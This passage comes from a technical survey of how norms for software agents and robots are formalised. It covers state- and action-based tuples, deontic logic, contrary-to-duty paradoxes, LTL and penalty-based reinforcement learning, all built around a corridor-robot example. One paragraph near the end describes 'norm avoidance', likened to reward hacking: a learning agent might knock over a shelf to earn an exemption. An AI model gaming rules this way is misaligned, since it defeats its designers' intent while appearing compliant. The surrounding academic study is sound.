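For the corridor, *δ* is prohibition, *X* contains every state in which the robot is in the corridor, and *E* contains those in which it is also moving against the arrows. The penalty *ρ* is 5 in each state in *E*, and *φ* turns the robot around. Turning the robot around ends the violation, which a fine cannot do. Without it, a robot that drove the wrong way for three steps could be fined three times for one trip.

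Fagundes and colleagues use almost the same norm in their simulation, where agents travel along lanes and each lane has an obligatory direction. Formal notation makes a rule precise, but it did not prevent an inconsistency here: the loss is 0.1 reward units in the text and 1.0 in the formal template.

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, build norms from actions. Their tuple contains a modality, a triggering action, a target action, a deadline and a penalty cost. In their disaster-response example, one norm is

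⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩.

The letter f stands for forbidden. For 3 time units after it finishes detecting a shock, the agent must not build a shelter. The penalty for building one is 5. Each detection creates a new copy of the norm with its own deadline. If detection starts at time 3 and takes 1 unit, the prohibition runs until time 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. Penalties add up across all the copies the agent violates.

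In this notation, the corridor norm might be

⟨f, enterCorridor, driveAgainstArrows, 6, 5⟩.

This works for a robot that crosses in fewer than 6 time units. But the prohibition ends after 6 units wherever the robot is, so a robot could enter, wait until then and drive the wrong way without breaking the norm. A longer deadline would prevent this, but only because the name of the target action already restricts the norm to places with arrows. The tuple also has no field for which agents the norm binds, because Shams and colleagues designed it for a single agent making its own plans.

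A third type of record uses logical formulas and ends a norm when something happens rather than after a fixed time. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a conditional norm as (*cond*, *Z*(*φ*), *d*, *san*). The norm comes into force in a state where the condition *cond* is true. *Z* is O for an obligation or F for a prohibition, and *φ* is the target, a formula that is true or false in each state. The norm stays in force until the agent obeys or violates it, or until the deadline formula *d* becomes true. The sanction *san* is a statement that becomes true after a violation. For one robot, *r*1, the corridor norm is

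(inCorridor(*r*1), F(againstArrows(*r*1)), outOfCorridor(*r*1), *r*1 pays 5).

A robot can no longer escape the rule by waiting, because only leaving the corridor ends the prohibition. The exception for a fallen shelf has to go into the target or the deadline. Adding "and the exit is clear" to the condition would not help if the shelf fell after the robot had entered, because the norm would already be in force and backing out would still violate it. With sets of states, the author would only have to remove the blocked states from *X*.

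Dell'Anna and colleagues' tuple has no field for agents, so the formulas have to name them, and this can put the penalty on the wrong agent. In one of their examples, two cars are at opposite ends of a narrow road. Car *c*1 must move and car *c*2 must wait, or *c*2 pays 10,000 euros. If *c*1 refuses to move while *c*2 waits, the combined obligation fails and *c*2 must pay the fine. The corridor has ten separate norms, one for each robot, which avoids this problem.

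*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) uses the same kind of norm without a sanction, because it deals only with which recorded runs should count as violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) uses a more detailed logic that ties each obligation to a particular norm and agent. However, this logic cannot represent two obligations with different deadlines at the same time, which makes it awkward for repeating duties such as filing a report every hour.

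### Beneficiaries, exceptions and rewards

López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, wanted one model that would cover obligations, prohibitions, social commitments and social codes. Their schema has seven fields, which the corridor norm could fill as follows:

| Field | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Normative goals | What the agents have to bring about or avoid | Not moving against the arrows |
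| Addressees | Agents responsible for this | All ten robots |
| Beneficiaries | Agents that gain from it | The same ten robots |
| Context | When the norm applies | The robot is in the corridor |
| Exceptions | When an agent is immune from punishment | A shelf blocks the exit |
| Rewards | What others do for agents that comply | None |
| Punishments | What others do to agents that don't | The operator takes 5 units |

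The schema requires at least one normative goal and one addressee. It also requires some context, because López y López and colleagues see no sense in a norm that always applies. ADICO allows such a norm, and assumes that a norm always applies if its conditions are missing. In the schema, the context and the exceptions can't share any elements, and neither can the rewards and the punishments. The sets of beneficiaries, exceptions, rewards and punishments can be empty.

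Listing a norm's beneficiaries shows who could claim compensation. In the corridor, each robot benefits from the other nine obeying, so the operator could divide a fine among the nine that lost 1 unit each. A rule protecting people who walk through the corridor would have the same addressees but different beneficiaries.

Rewards and punishments are goals for other agents to achieve, so they can be anything that an agent can bring about. A second norm, which López y López and colleagues call an enforcement norm, obliges an agent to carry out the punishment. Its context includes the violation of the original norm, and its goals include every punishment listed in the original norm. In the corridor example, it would oblige the operator to take 5 units from any robot that has driven the wrong way. This link keeps the two norms consistent, so robots know what to expect and the operator has no authority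 to take 50 units.

The schema is detailed, but it has no field for a deadline and none that separates obligations from prohibitions, so whoever writes a norm has to phrase a prohibition as a goal to avoid something. It is the best of these notations for working out who owes what to whom, but it would need a deadline field to express a rule such as "return the battery by noon".

### What each notation can express

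An author can work around most of these gaps, for example by adding a clock or a count of past offences to the description of a state. The table shows what each notation provides without such additions.

| Notation | Actions or states | Time | Roles | Repeated violation | Penalties other than a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADICO (Crawford and Ostrom) | Both | In words, within the conditions or aim | Attributes field | Further rules for second and later offences | Yes, such as losing a vote or a position |
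| State-based tuple (Fagundes and colleagues) | States | No deadline | Only as features of the agent's state | A penalty for each violating state detected | Yes, a forced change of state |
| Action-based tuple (Shams and colleagues) | Actions | A number of time units after the trigger | None | A new copy for each trigger, with costs added up | No |
| Conditional norm (Dell'Anna and colleagues) | States | Until a formula becomes true | Only by naming agents in the formulas | No count, since a sanction is either true or not | Yes, any statement |
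| Seven-field schema (López y López and colleagues) | States, with actions recast as goals | No deadline | Addressees and beneficiaries | No count, though a further norm can respond | Yes, any goal for another agent |

The choice between actions and states affects how easily an agent can comply. An agent can avoid a forbidden action by not doing it, but to avoid a forbidden state it has to predict where its actions will lead. Winikoff and colleagues note that the usual platforms for programming agents with explicit goals and plans don't provide such prediction. They suggest replacing the forbidden state with the action that leads to it, so that "must not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "must not board without a ticket". This often works, but a passenger who boards with a ticket and then loses it violates only the original version.

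The notations in the table cover repeated violations least well. Ostrom describes rules that increase the penalty for a second or third offence, as many drunk-driving laws do. None of the other notations has a place for an agent's record, so the escalating fines in the Cournot experiment would need either a separate norm for each level or a count of offences in the state.

The state-based tuple is probably the best fit for the corridor rule alone. Cameras can observe a robot's position and direction, the rule needs no deadline, and the author can exempt a blocked exit by removing some states from the context. The conditional norm would better suit a rule about returning batteries.

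### Norms in plain sentences

Norms for language-model agents are usually plain sentences. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), the main attraction is that nobody has to translate them into logic by hand and the model can take the situation into account. A model given "Do not drive against the arrows in the corridor" may well infer that it should back out when a shelf blocks its way. A program that follows the conditional norm will back out only if somebody wrote in that exception.

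A short sentence can also contain most of the six parts. In the clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, the instruction to book before ending the call had an obligation, a target and a deadline. But an author can leave parts out, and a missing part is harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in a form with an empty field. The model then has to guess what is missing. Two robots running on different models might disagree about whether reversing counts as driving, and the operator might disagree with both.

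*Contemporary Agent Technology* points out that formal rules could also let designers prove that certain bad states, such as gridlock, would never occur if the agents obeyed. Such a proof needs an exact definition of obedience, which a sentence in ordinary language rarely provides.

A system can use both forms, giving the agent a sentence and the monitoring program a structured record. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a good reason to keep a structured record even when the agents work in natural language. The grammar describes external limits on behaviour, not how an agent reasons, so the same record can apply to any model.

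### Filling slots before writing the sentence

*Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether slots help a language model write better rules. The program receives a goal, a list of the roles, places and objects in a setting, and a list of the logs kept there. It must write a plain-language rule that someone can check against those logs. For a restaurant with check-in records, for example, a model that is simply given the request may write a fluent attendance policy that relies on tracking systems or staff testimony, neither of which the restaurant records.

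Their program fills five slots before it writes any prose. For the corridor, they might contain:

- Scope: delivery robots in the corridor
- Trigger: a robot enters
- Norm: it must not drive against the arrows
- Evidence: recordings from the cameras at both ends
- Procedure: the operator checks which camera saw the robot first, and charges 5 units if it was the one at the exit

Enforcement depends on evidence, but none of the older notations has a field for it. The notation here, however, has no separate fields for the penalty and the deadline.

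The program collects candidates for each slot from templates, from the lists of roles and logs, and from a language model's suggestions. It discards suggestions that refer to things the setting doesn't contain. Then it tries 200 changes to the combination, such as replacing one slot or changing the trigger and the evidence together. An internal score *s* rates each combination, and the program accepts a change from *s* to *s*′ with probability

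min(1, exp((*s*′ − *s*)/0.08)).

It therefore always accepts an improvement and accepts a drop of 0.08 about 37% of the time. Accepting some drops helps it escape combinations that no single change would improve. Finally, it turns the best combination into a sentence and polishes the wording, rejecting any rewrite that loses a required log or other essential detail.

Kong and colleagues used 88 of the benchmark's 116 goals for the main test, with three runs each. GPT-5.1 graded the rules for specificity, executability, fluency, readability and faithfulness, without being told which method had produced them. A stricter grade also penalised vague references to evidence, and a separate automatic check tested whether the chosen slots were feasible.

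| Method | Average quality | Stricter quality grade | Passed the feasibility check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the model | 68.8% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| Output forced into a schema | 59.3% | 68.8% | 4.2% |
| Five slots without the search | 63.7% | 71.7% | 46.2% |
| Search without the model's suggestions | 67.2% | 70.5% | 77.3% |
| Full method | 81.0% | 86.4% | 51.1% |

Forcing the output into a schema raised the rules' specificity grade from 60.4% to 72.7% but lowered their readability grade from 79.8% to 47.7%. The schema guaranteed that every field had an entry, but it did not guarantee that the entries fitted together or that the logs existed. The full method did much better, with a fluency grade of 92.5% compared with 64.5% without the search. Some of its advantage may come from the final polishing, because a search over slots should not by itself make sentences smoother.

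The feasibility check is a rough measure. It agreed with human judgments on 64% of tasks, and a version of the program that ignored the logs passed it 74.6% of the time, more often than the full method. When three people examined the rules for 48 tasks, they found 75.0% of the full method's rules strictly executable and 81.3% of those written without the model's suggestions. They still preferred the full method's rules overall.

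Kong and colleagues tested which slots mattered most by replacing the candidates for one slot at a time with candidates from unrelated goals. Quality fell most when they corrupted the norm slot, followed by the scope and the trigger. Corrupting the evidence or procedure slot made little difference, although they had expected the evidence slot to be the most fragile. The three sensitive slots correspond roughly to the modality, target, addressee and context of the older notations. The result may partly reflect the grading, since four of the five grades concern the text rather than whether somebody could enforce it.

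The main reported gain also depends on the model. The main test used GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. When GPT-5.1 wrote rules from a direct request, none passed the feasibility check. However, the published composite score implies that their average quality was about 84%, higher than the full method achieved with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.1 graded its own rules, so this figure may be too high. Even so, the slots probably help newer models less with writing good prose than with keeping a rule tied to evidence that exists.

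A further test used 53 tasks drawn from real policies, including the GitLab company handbook. Every method received a card that already listed the context, the trigger, the required conduct and the evidence. All of the full method's rules passed the feasibility check, as did 62.3% of the rules from a direct request. In the main test, none of the directly requested rules had passed. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but much of the benefit seems to come from working out the parts of the rule beforehand. Incorrect descriptions of the setting lowered the full method's quality by 9.7 points, while irrelevant additions lowered it by 2.1. Kong and colleagues graded the rules only as texts, so it remains unknown whether agents would obey them more often than rules written without slots.

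## Obligation and prohibition

An agent violates an obligation when the target does not come about in time, and a prohibition when the target comes about while the norm is in force. A norm that applies at a single moment can be written as either kind. As in the state-based tuple, let the context be a set of states *X* and the target a subset *E* of *X*. An agent in *X* violates an obligation to be in *E* if it is outside *E*, and a prohibition on *E* if it is inside, so prohibiting *E* is the same as obliging the agent to be in the rest of *X*.

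In the corridor, a robot is either moving with the arrows, moving against them or waiting. Prohibiting movement against the arrows is therefore the same as obliging the robot to move with them or wait. The rule "robots must move with the arrows" is stricter, because a waiting robot would violate it.

Norms about actions work the same way if an agent performs one action at a time. The agent violates an obligation to do *a* by doing anything else, and a prohibition on *a* by doing *a*. Prohibiting *a* is therefore the same as obliging the agent to choose one of the other available actions. This equivalence depends on the list of actions staying fixed. If a software update lets robots tow each other, a prohibition on driving against the arrows allows towing, but an obligation to "drive with the arrows or wait" rules it out.

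In a common notation, O(*p*|*q*) means that *p* is obligatory when *q* is true, and F(*p*|*q*) means that *p* is forbidden when *q* is true. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) defines F(*p*|*q*) as O(¬*p*|*q*), where ¬ means "not". A state violates O(*p*|*q*) if *q* is true and *p* is false in that state.

### Achieving a target and maintaining it

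The symmetry between obligation and prohibition fails once a norm covers more than one moment. Suppose a robot is either at a charger or elsewhere at each of ten steps, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Only the pattern in which the robot is always elsewhere violates an obligation to visit the charger within the ten steps. The other 1,023 patterns violate a prohibition on being at the charger. An obligation to be elsewhere at some point would be a poor substitute for the prohibition, because a robot could meet it while spending nine of the ten steps at the charger. The correct substitute is an obligation to be elsewhere at every step.

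Researchers call an obligation that one success can meet an achievement obligation, and one that must hold throughout a maintenance obligation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, define both in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how facts change along a run. In LTL, *φ* U *ψ* means that *ψ* becomes true at some moment and *φ* is true at every moment before it. With *q* as the trigger, *p* as the target and *d* as the deadline, an agent violates each kind of obligation if the following pattern begins at any point in the run:

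| Obligation | Violating pattern | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | *q* and ¬*p* | A robot is in the corridor with its brakes switched off |
| Maintenance | *q* and (¬*d* U ¬*p*) | A robot enters the corridor and turns against the arrows before leaving |
| Achievement | *q* and (¬*p* U *d*) | A robot borrows a battery, and noon comes before it returns the battery |

The formulas specify details that a sentence can leave open. Returning the battery exactly at noon is too late, because *p* has to become true before *d* does. If *d* never becomes true, an achievement obligation cannot be violated, so the battery rule needs a deadline.

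An agent's own action can trigger an obligation. In an example from *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again. An obligation in their system persists until something explicitly ends it, so whoever writes the norms does not have to restate it after every unrelated action. The door example sets no deadline, however, so it has the same gap as a battery rule without a date.

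*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses both kinds of norm in a simulated orchard. Agents there earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. One prohibition bans moving to a cell that has apples and lies in another agent's territory. The prohibition consists of a set of actions and an effect, and an agent violates it when one of those actions produces the effect. One obligation requires agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within the next 20 steps when it is more than 30% polluted. The obligation consists of a trigger, a target and a time limit.

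Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call the distinction "not fundamental", since negating the effect turns one kind of norm into the other, but their agents handle the two differently. While collecting apples, an agent counts a cost against each forbidden move. When an obligation is triggered, the agent stops maximising apples and plans the lowest-cost route to the target. It handles multiple obligations in the order they were triggered. This is simple, but an agent could miss a short deadline while working on an earlier obligation that has plenty of time left.

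### Boarding and being aboard

"Do not board without a ticket" forbids an action, while "do not be aboard without a ticket" forbids a state. As the discussion of notations showed, a passenger who loses a ticket during the journey violates only the rule about being aboard. The two rules also differ in other cases:

| What happens | Do not board without a ticket | Do not be aboard without a ticket |
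|---|---|---|
| The passenger boards without a ticket | Violation | Violation |
| The ticket is valid for two stops and the passenger stays on for five | No violation | Violation after the second stop |
| A friend on the train hands over a ticket as the passenger steps in | Violation | No violation |

The rules also differ in how they affect a passenger who is already travelling without a ticket. The rule about being aboard gives the passenger a reason to buy one from the conductor or get off, but the rule about boarding doesn't apply again until the next train.

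In software, replacing actions with states can make a prohibition too broad. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni worked with learning agents whose environment records facts about each state but not the agent's action. A state with a red traffic light, for example, doesn't show whether the car is about to stop. They therefore described each action by the states before and after it. In their test game, a merchant crosses a forest and collects wood and ore to sell. "Cut down a tree" became "be at a tree, then be at cut wood", but a ban on that sequence would also forbid the merchant to walk from a tree to a neighbouring cell where cut wood already lay. The 2024 version by Neufeld and colleagues avoids this problem by recording the action at each step as well as the state.

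### What permission adds

A permission can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted if no norm prohibits it. The corridor rule does not cover robots that wait, so waiting is weakly permitted. Weak permission adds no information to a complete list of prohibitions.

A strong permission is an explicit exception to another norm. For example, the permission "A robot may drive against the arrows if a shelf blocks the exit" means that some trips against the arrows no longer count as violations. The norm's author could instead narrow the context of the original norm, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that accounting for every exception this way might be tedious. A separate permission is easier to add or withdraw.

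No agent can violate a permission. A robot that is permitted to back out but stays has done nothing wrong. This also means that a permission alone does not oblige the other robots to make room. If they have to let the trapped robot out, the operator must give them a separate obligation to do so.

### Standard deontic logic

The benchmark among deontic logics is standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces to work by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. O*φ* means that *φ* is obligatory, F*φ* that it is forbidden and P*φ* that it is permitted. Any one of these can define the other two:

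- F*φ* is the same as O¬*φ*.
- P*φ* is the same as ¬O¬*φ*.

The system adds three principles to ordinary logic:

- If O(*φ* → *ψ*) and O*φ*, then O*ψ*. An obligation carries over to whatever an obligatory "if … then" derives from it.
- If O*φ*, then ¬O¬*φ*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If *φ* is a logical truth, then O*φ*. Logicians accept this mainly because it makes the system easier to work with.

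The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things could be. Relative to each world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everybody in them does what they ought to do. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. In the acceptable worlds for the corridor, robots move with the arrows or wait. The actual world need not be acceptable, so O*φ* does not imply *φ*, and the logic can represent violations.

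The principle against conflict amounts to assuming that there is always at least one acceptable world. This is a strong assumption about real rulebooks, whose separate norms can clash. Dropping the principle is not enough, because under the other two principles O*φ* and O¬*φ* would still combine into an obligation to bring about a contradiction, which would make everything obligatory.

In this system, if *φ* logically implies *ψ*, then O*φ* implies O*ψ*. A robot that must deliver a parcel is therefore also obliged to deliver it or burn it. This is harmless if "must" only describes what is true in acceptable worlds, but misleading if the robot treats each derived obligation as a separate instruction, because it could then satisfy this one by burning the parcel.

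### Defining duties by their violation

In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation in terms of necessity. Let V stand for "a violation has occurred" and □ for "necessarily". Then

O*φ* = □(¬*φ* → V).

In words, *φ* is obligatory when its absence necessarily leads to a violation. Anderson also assumed that V can be avoided, and the principle against conflict follows from this. If both *φ* and ¬*φ* were obligatory, V would be true whether *φ* was true or false, and so unavoidable.

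Reading V in this reduction as a violation keeps the breach separate from the operator's response to it. Accounts of the reduction often describe V as a sanction instead, as AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) does. But if V meant an actual fine, a robot that drove the wrong way without being caught on camera would not have broken the rule.

The computer scientist John-Jules Meyer adapted the idea to actions in 1988. In his notation, [*a*]V means that V is true after every possible performance of the action *a*. This gives the following definitions:

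- F(*a*) = [*a*]V, so *a* is forbidden if doing it always leads to a violation.
- O(*a*) = [not-*a*]V, so *a* is obligatory if doing anything else always leads to a violation.
- P(*a*) = ¬F(*a*), so *a* is permitted if it can be done without leading to a violation.

Each reduction expresses one of the two railway rules directly. In Anderson's form, being aboard without a ticket necessarily brings V. In Meyer's form, [board]V is true if the passenger has no ticket, which means that boarding leads to V. A passenger who boards with a ticket and loses it later has not performed the action that leads to V.

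Both definitions misclassify acts that nobody can perform. If a gate makes it impossible to drive against the arrows, it is vacuously true that every wrong-way trip leads to V, because there are no such trips. Driving the wrong way then counts as forbidden even if nobody has made a rule about it. To distinguish a norm from a gate, a designer has to also require that the agent can perform the act.

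### A duty that arises from breaking another

Suppose that the operator wants a robot that drives the wrong way to switch on a warning light, and wants the light off at other times so that it keeps its meaning. The duty to switch on the light is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when an agent breaks another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly hard to formalise. With *w* for "the robot drives the wrong way" and *l* for "the light is on", Chisholm's puzzle for the corridor has four sentences:

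| Name | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow rule | The robot must not drive the wrong way | O¬*w* |
| Light-off rule | It must be that if the robot does not drive the wrong way, its light is off | O(¬*w* → ¬*l*) |
| Fallback duty | If the robot drives the wrong way, its light must be on | *w* → O*l* |
| Fact | The robot drives the wrong way | *w* |

In ordinary language these sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

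1. The arrow rule and the light-off rule together give O¬*l*, so the light must be off.
2. The fact and the fallback duty together give O*l*, so the light must be on.
3. The principle against conflict does not allow both.

Writing the two conditional sentences in the same form, with O in front of the whole fallback duty, removes the contradiction but leaves the fallback duty without content. The resulting formula, O(*w* → *l*), already follows from the arrow rule. In every acceptable world *w* is false, which makes "if *w*, then *l*" true whether or not *l* is true. O(*w* → ¬*l*) follows for the same reason, so the logic equally requires the light to be off during a wrong-way trip.

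The other option is to move O inside the light-off rule, giving ¬*w* → O¬*l*. This follows from the fact that the robot drives the wrong way alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. For the same reason, it would be true that if the robot does not drive the wrong way, it must explode. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same pattern in standard deontic logic and many similar systems, where the sentences are either inconsistent or not independent.

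Rules for damage control in multiagent systems all set fallback duties, which apply once something has gone wrong. A logic that cannot represent these duties cannot specify what an agent should do in that situation. In a driving example from AIhub, a car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the one behind comes closer, the car should slow down to leave more space in front.

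### Conditional obligation

One repair is to treat conditional obligation as a basic notion instead of building it from O and "if … then". Logicians call this dyadic deontic logic, since O(*p*|*q*) takes two statements. Its usual interpretation ranks the possible worlds from best to worst, and O(*p*|*q*) is true if *p* is true in the best of the worlds where *q* is true. A suitable ranking for the corridor is:

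1. The robot obeys the arrows with its light off.
2. It obeys the arrows with its light on.
3. It drives the wrong way with its light on.
4. It drives the wrong way with its light off.

The best world overall has no wrong-way driving, so the arrow rule holds. The best world where the robot obeys that rule has the light off, and the best world where it drives the wrong way has the light on. All the rules are true together, and none is redundant.

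However, designers can no longer draw every conclusion they would like. Deriving O*l* from O(*l*|*w*) and the fact *w* is called factual detachment. Deriving O¬*l* from the arrow rule and O(¬*l*|¬*w*) is called deontic detachment. Allowing both brings back the contradiction. Designers need factual detachment to derive that a robot driving the wrong way must switch on its light, and deontic detachment to derive that a robot still planning its trip must leave the light off. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni use factual detachment, which suits a program that has to react to the current state.

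A ranking also does not guarantee that a general duty applies in a special case. Robots may drive the wrong way in the best world with a blocked exit, even if they never do in the best world overall. This is useful for exceptions, but without a further assumption, it does not follow that the arrow rule still applies to a robot carrying a red parcel. Stronger inference rules can bring back the old paradoxes. Van der Torre and Tan analyse versions of these paradoxes in dyadic logic, and respond by dividing derivations into two phases. A derivation may combine obligations in the first phase but only weaken them in the second.

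### Chains of duty and reparation

A different repair arranges duties in order. Guido Governatori and colleagues developed an operator for this, written ⊗. A chain for the corridor could be

do not drive the wrong way ⊗ pay 5 units ⊗ stay parked for an hour.

The robot must obey the arrows. If it does not, it must pay, and if it does not pay, it must stay parked. This chain of duties avoids Chisholm's contradiction because it never derives a duty from the assumption that the robot obeyed an earlier one. It also gives the operator a clear next step after each failure.

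The effect of a chain of duties depends on whether the designer counts a robot that drives the wrong way and then pays as compliant. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni distinguish full compliance, in which a run violates no duty, from weak compliance, in which the agent fulfils the fallback for each duty it breaks. They prove that neither standard alone captures the purpose of a fallback duty. Deleting the fallback changes nothing for a program that must be fully compliant, because a fully compliant run never triggers it. If weak compliance is enough, the designer can usually delete the original duty without any effect, because the agent only has to meet the fallback.

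Weak compliance suits cases where the fallback makes up for the breach, such as paying compensation under a contract. The fallback in the corridor chain does not, since the robot pays 5 units after costing the others 9. For some breaches, no fallback can be enough. A standard example is "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently", where weak compliance would permit any number of killings as long as they were gentle. The light-off rule applies to robots that have obeyed, so it does not fit naturally into a chain, and the operator would have to write it as a separate norm.

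### Temporal logic and learning agents

Engineers already use LTL to state safety requirements for agents that learn by trial and error, so it would be convenient if LTL could also express norms. Governatori argued in 2015 that it cannot, and *Expressibility of norms in temporal logic* (2016) responded to that argument. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni show that whether LTL can express norms depends on what "express" means.

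LTL cannot express conditional obligation in the sense of having a formula that behaves like O(*p*|*q*). Suppose such a formula existed and was true on exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would then mean that *p* is not obligatory when *q* is true. That is a permission, which no run can violate, so the negation would have to be true on every run. On any run that complies with the obligation, both the formula and its negation would then be true, which is a contradiction.

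LTL can often express a norm in the sense of describing the runs that comply with it. For O(*p*|*q*), the formula G(*q* → *p*) is enough, where G means "always". The formula does not state that anyone has a duty, but a monitoring program usually needs only the description of compliance. Neufeld and colleagues also give an algorithm that translates a whole set of norms, including exceptions. It checks every combination of the basic facts, so each additional fact doubles the work, but it only has to run once.

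Fallback duties remain a problem for this approach. In one version of the merchant game, bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant must avoid those areas, but if attacked, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting. It has to cross one dangerous area to reach the market but can avoid the other. Under the formula for full compliance, it could never leave the area around its home. Under weak compliance, its best route crossed both dangerous areas, and it gave up its goods to the bandits. Neufeld and colleagues worked out these routes by hand from the formulas. A separate program that ruled out unsuitable actions at each step produced the intended behaviour.

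Their 2024 method keeps LTL but gives each norm its own formula and number. It builds on the restraining bolt, a 2019 technique that gives a learning agent extra reward for satisfying a formula. Such rewards can backfire for conditional norms, because an agent also satisfies "if *q*, then *p*" whenever *q* is false. In a small example, a merchant earned 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for delivering it, with rewards discounted by 10% per step. The reward for compliance had to exceed 103.1 points per step to stop the merchant from cutting wood, but it also had to be below 60.0 to stop the merchant from lingering among the bandits to collect it for longer.

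Neufeld and colleagues therefore replaced rewards for compliance with penalties for violation, a numerical version of Anderson's idea. In the bandit example, the penalty was 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over the goods. The merchant crossed the area it could not avoid, gave up its goods there, and then avoided the other one. Separate penalties preserve the difference between the original duty and the fallback, which a single formula loses. In the corridor, the penalty might be 5 units for a wrong-way trip and another 2 for leaving the light off. A robot would then score 0 if it obeyed, 4 − 5 = −1 if it drove the wrong way with its light on, and −3 if it did so with its light off, so a robot that had to back out would still have a reason to switch on its light.

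The penalties in that experiment came from trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculate them instead in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025). For the two bandit norms, their algorithm gave penalties of 2.9 and 67.7. They prove that an agent that learns the best behaviour under the calculated penalties will violate the norms as little as possible, in order of priority. However, calculating the penalties for another pair of norms in the same small game took about two and a half hours and needed a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

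In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) extended the method to neural networks playing a version of Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and can sometimes eat ghosts for extra points. They compared agents trained only to score points with agents that also received penalties. The figures below are for PPO, one of the two training algorithms they used.

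| Norms in force | Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never eat a ghost | Ghosts eaten per game | 3.64 | 0.005 |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | Games with a violation | 72.7% | 5.6% |
| Both of these, plus a duty to pause after eating a ghost | Missed pauses per game | 3.39 | 0.003 |

With all three norms in force, the penalised agents ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to eat one by the deadline in 3.3% of games. This is close to the best possible result, since meeting the deadline required eating one ghost despite the prohibition. The agents had therefore learned a fallback duty that they could not have learned from a single LTL formula.

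The achievement obligation was harder to learn than the prohibition, especially when agents received only images of the game and a record of each norm's status. With DQN, the other training algorithm, these agents ate a ghost in fewer than one game in a thousand under the prohibition, but missed the deadline in 13.9% of games under the obligation. When both norms applied, training from images failed. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty under the obligation is delayed. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this delay, which makes it hard for an agent to connect the penalty with its earlier failure to act.

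The 2026 method searches for suitable penalties rather than calculating them. For each set of norms, it tries 100 combinations of penalties and trains five agents on each combination. This takes roughly 2,500 hours of processor time for the longest training runs, which last about five hours per agent. The method also assumes that it is given correct facts about each state, such as whether the player has just eaten a ghost.

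When a system penalises only violations, an agent can also avoid a conditional duty by preventing its condition from being met. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls the gaming of norms by learning agents "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designer wanted. For example, if robots may drive against the arrows whenever a shelf blocks the exit, a robot could learn to knock over the shelf so that it blocks the exit.

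## Context: when, for whom and how long a norm applies

A norm's context is the circumstances in which it applies, including whom it binds and for how long. A robot that knocks over a shelf to gain an exemption is exploiting the norm's context. A designer can define a context by a set of states, by an event that triggers the norm, or by an agent's role. These definitions usually agree, so the designer may not notice how they differ until an unusual case arises.

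### States, events and roles

For the corridor, the three definitions could be:

- States: the norm applies while a robot is in the corridor.
- Event: the norm applies once a robot has driven in through the entrance, until it leaves.
- Role: the norm applies to every delivery robot.

All three cover a delivery robot on an ordinary trip, but they disagree about other cases:

| Situation | States | Event | Role |
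|---|---|---|---|
| A technician carries a delivery robot into the corridor and switches it on | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| A cleaning robot drives in | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| A cleaning robot takes over a delivery halfway along | Applies | Applies | Applies from then on |
| A delivery robot meets arrows painted in the loading bay | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

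Most norms need a context that combines conditions, such as the type of agent and its location. "A delivery robot in the corridor" covers a delivery robot that a technician carried into the corridor, but not a cleaning robot there or a delivery robot in the loading bay.

An agent can be in several contexts at once. *An Approach to Operationalize Regulative Norms in Multiagent Systems* (Felicíssimo, Briot and Lucena) sorts norms by whether they apply to everyone in an environment (such as a country), everyone in an organisation, everyone in a role, or the parties to one interaction. The context can also supply part of a norm's content. In *How to Concretize Norms in NMAS?*, Felicíssimo, Briot and colleagues give a television example in which every broadcaster must show an age rating. An agent broadcasting for Australia's ABC has to use the ratings 12, 14 and 18, while one working for the Nine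 network has to use 15 and 18. Their software gives each agent the norms that currently bind it, so an agent that changes employer does not need to know the new rules in advance.

### The life of a norm

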